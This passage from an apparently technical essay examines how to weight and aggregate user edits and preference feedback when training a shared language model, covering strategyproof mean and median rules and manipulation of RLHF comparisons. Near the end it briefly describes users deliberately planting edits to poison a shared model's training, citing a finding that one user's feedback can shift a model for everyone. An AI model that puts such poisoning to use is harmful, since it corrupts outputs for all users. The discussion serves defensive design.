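Coyne finds all three in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the InstructGPT models to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which is extension. Anthropic's researchers let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classifies as evidence. *Jury Learning* is an example of authority, although the developer who chooses the jury keeps much of the power.

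A company that removes editors who disagree with its staff can't also claim that the remaining editors speak for the public. Coyne warns that such claims can make the company appear to have handed responsibility to the editors when it has kept control. It is easier to treat edits as both evidence and authority, since people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries are often right and partly because their members are chosen at random.

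Ordinary edit logs fit none of the roles well. A user who shortens an email is deciding what they need in that email, not what the model should write for everyone. The edits are evidence of what users want, but users choose whether to edit, so counting the editors equally doesn't make them representative. If a group makes up 30% of all users but only 10% of those who edit, a pollster would give each of its members a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 0.78. The few members who edit then represent the whole group, and an odd habit of one of them has three times as much effect as it would if everyone counted equally.

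Coyne mainly recommends separating the questions and choosing a role for each. In a medical answer, corrections to a dose should be weighted by the editor's accuracy. The company can decide spelling and format itself and have editors apply its style guide. Patients could reasonably claim an equal say in how bluntly the answer should describe a poor prognosis. A single weight per editor can't do all of this, because a pharmacist who is right about the dose has no special claim to decide the tone.

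### Exaggeration under a mean and a median

People sometimes distort their input when they know how it affects a shared result. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the clothing company Zara, which used store managers' shipment requests to forecast demand. Managers often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce.

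A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. The mean is not strategyproof. Suppose five editors choose the number of sentences in a summary. Four of them want 2, 3, 5 and 6 sentences, and the fifth wants 6. If the fifth editor reports 6, the mean is 4.4, but if they report 14, the mean is 6, which is the length they want.

| The fifth editor's report | Mean of the five | Median of the five |
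|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4.4 | 5 |
| 14 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3 |

The fifth editor moves the mean to exactly 6 by asking for 14 sentences. The same exaggeration doesn't affect the median, which depends only on how many reports lie on each side of it. The fifth editor is already above the median and can move it only by reporting less than 5, which would lower it, away from the length that editor wants.

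This argument requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person has one favorite value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. The preferences of an editor who wants 6 sentences or, failing that, as few as possible are not single-peaked. That editor prefers 3 sentences to 5 and can get 3 by reporting 1 instead of 6.

The median resists exaggeration but loses some accuracy. If all five editors are honest, the sum of squared errors is 13.2 for the mean and 15 for the median. In the worst case, just over half of a large group want one value and the rest want another. The median is then the majority's value, and its squared error is almost twice the mean's. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy can grow with the complexity of the model. If a developer predicts the preferred length with a formula that has *d* coefficients, the best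 strategyproof rule without randomness can have up to *d* + 1 times the smallest possible squared error. With five coefficients, that is a factor of six. A lottery can reduce the factor to 1.75 if editors care about the size of the error, but it can't reduce the factor if they care about the square of the error.

These are worst cases, and honest reports matter too, since a mean of exaggerated numbers is also inaccurate. Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people misreported more under ordinary least squares, which generalizes the mean, than under a strategyproof alternative.

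### Several decisions at once

Editors usually disagree about more than one number. Suppose three editors are dividing an answer of fixed length among benefits, risks and costs, and each wants to give all of it to a different topic. The median share for every topic is then zero, which leaves an empty answer.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) study this problem for public money in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*. They assume that people judge a budget by adding up its differences from their ideal, item by item. Choosing the budget with the smallest total distance to everyone's ideal is then strategyproof, but it can leave a large minority with nothing. If 100 people want to spend everything on one project and 99 want to spend it on another, the first project gets the whole budget.

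Freeman and colleagues construct another strategyproof rule that would split this budget about evenly. It adds artificial votes to the real ones, takes the median for each item, and shifts the artificial votes until the medians add up to 100%. But the rule sometimes selects a budget when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. They prove that no rule in their family can avoid this if it divides the money in proportion to support.

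The result depends on how people measure distance. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) shows that if voters care about straight-line distance instead, the point with the smallest total distance is no longer strategyproof, even in two dimensions. In a simple example, a voter who is honest ends up about 15% further from their target than if they had lied, and in specially constructed cases the ratio can be arbitrarily large. However, no minority can drag the point arbitrarily far, whereas a single voter can move a mean anywhere. The possible gain from lying is also limited when there are many voters whose wishes are spread out smoothly.

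In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues ran 82 polls in Israel and analyzed 1,778 sets of answers that passed attention checks. Almost 90% of participants answered consistently with single-peaked preferences or a similar condition. But fewer than 10% both treated increases and decreases alike and gave every item equal importance, as both distance models require. These results are encouraging for medians of one number, but much less so for the proofs about several numbers. Word-level edit distance has the same weakness because it gives every changed word equal importance.

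### Strategic answers in preference training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can also manipulate training on comparisons. Its simplest example has two people and two texts with two features each, which could be concision and friendliness. The first text scores 0.5 on both features, and the second scores 0.75 on concision and 0 on friendliness. One person cares only about concision and the other only about friendliness, so the first text has the higher total benefit (1 versus 0.75).

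Suppose the first person now answers as if they disliked friendliness as much as the other likes it. The two views on friendliness cancel out, so only concision counts and training favors the second text. By lying, the first person raises their own benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the other person's to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one dishonest person can eliminate almost all of the group's benefit under an existing training method.

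They also prove that with *k* people, a method that fully prevents gaming (a "strategyproof" method) cannot guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable benefit, which is a tenth for ten people. This follows from a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

Their own method gives up a little strategyproofness to get a better result. It estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and then chooses the model that scores best under a cautious estimate of these medians. The gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, and if the number of people also grows, the result approaches the best one. But the proof assumes that a model can produce any combination of features. This isn't true of writing, because a text that covers every detail can't also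 be very short.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find a subtler way to cheat. Someone with a slight preference for "a vital role" over "a vitally important role" might choose it 60% of the time, and training treats that inconsistency as a sign of a weak preference. If they choose it every time instead, they gain influence without ever picking a text they like less. The problem disappears if everyone already answers consistently, or if each question is decided by a vote that ignores how strongly people feel.

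Such votes are strategyproof in their model, but they overrule a few people who care strongly in favor of many who hardly care. In theory, the resulting loss of benefit has no limit. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each question lost only a limited part of the best achievable benefit on four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, answers by language models and trolley problems. These data are more relevant to a developer than the theoretical worst case, although all four sets consist of choices between two options, not edits.

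Another approach is to pay people for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that can reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers crowd workers who misreport to gain payment or lasting influence. Payments are practical for hired annotators, but much less so for users who happen to correct an email.

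### How far this applies to edits

Most users have little reason to exaggerate. An editor who wants the model to write 6 sentences but lengthens the summary to 14 is left with a summary too long for their own use. Most users are also unlikely to know that their edits train a shared model, or to believe that one edit would make a difference.

Users have more incentive to game the rule when they know about the training and care about the result. A company might want a chatbot to describe its product favorably, and an activist might want a political answer to change. They can copy the text they need, then leave a different version in the log. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that feedback from a single ordinary user can change a shared model's behavior for everyone.

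Each way of counting can also be gamed. People can gain influence by making needless changes if every edit counts, by correcting more outputs if every version counts, or by opening more accounts if every person counts. Hired editors who are paid per text may leave errors alone to save time, which looks like approval in the data, while those paid per edit may change things that were fine.

Editors can also vote tactically, because edits depend on each other. Suppose an edit needs four votes in the running example. "Plays" passes with six, but no repair of "vital important" has more than three, so the error stays. If A6 gives up "vitally important" and deletes "important" instead, that deletion gets its fourth vote and the result is "plays a vital role". A6 has misreported their favorite version, but they probably prefer this result to the faulty sentence, and most of the others probably do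 too. A developer who wants this outcome should let editors rank the repairs, so they don't have to guess which will be popular.

A per-editor model removes most of the incentive to game the rule, as long as each user's edits affect only that user's outputs. For a shared model, the developer can limit each person's total weight, take medians of quantities such as length, and hold one vote per person on separate questions. These rules discard information about how strongly people feel, so they are a poor choice if a few users have much more at stake than the rest. However, the developer can publish them with less risk, since people with single-peaked preferences about length have no reason to lie even if they know the developer takes the median.
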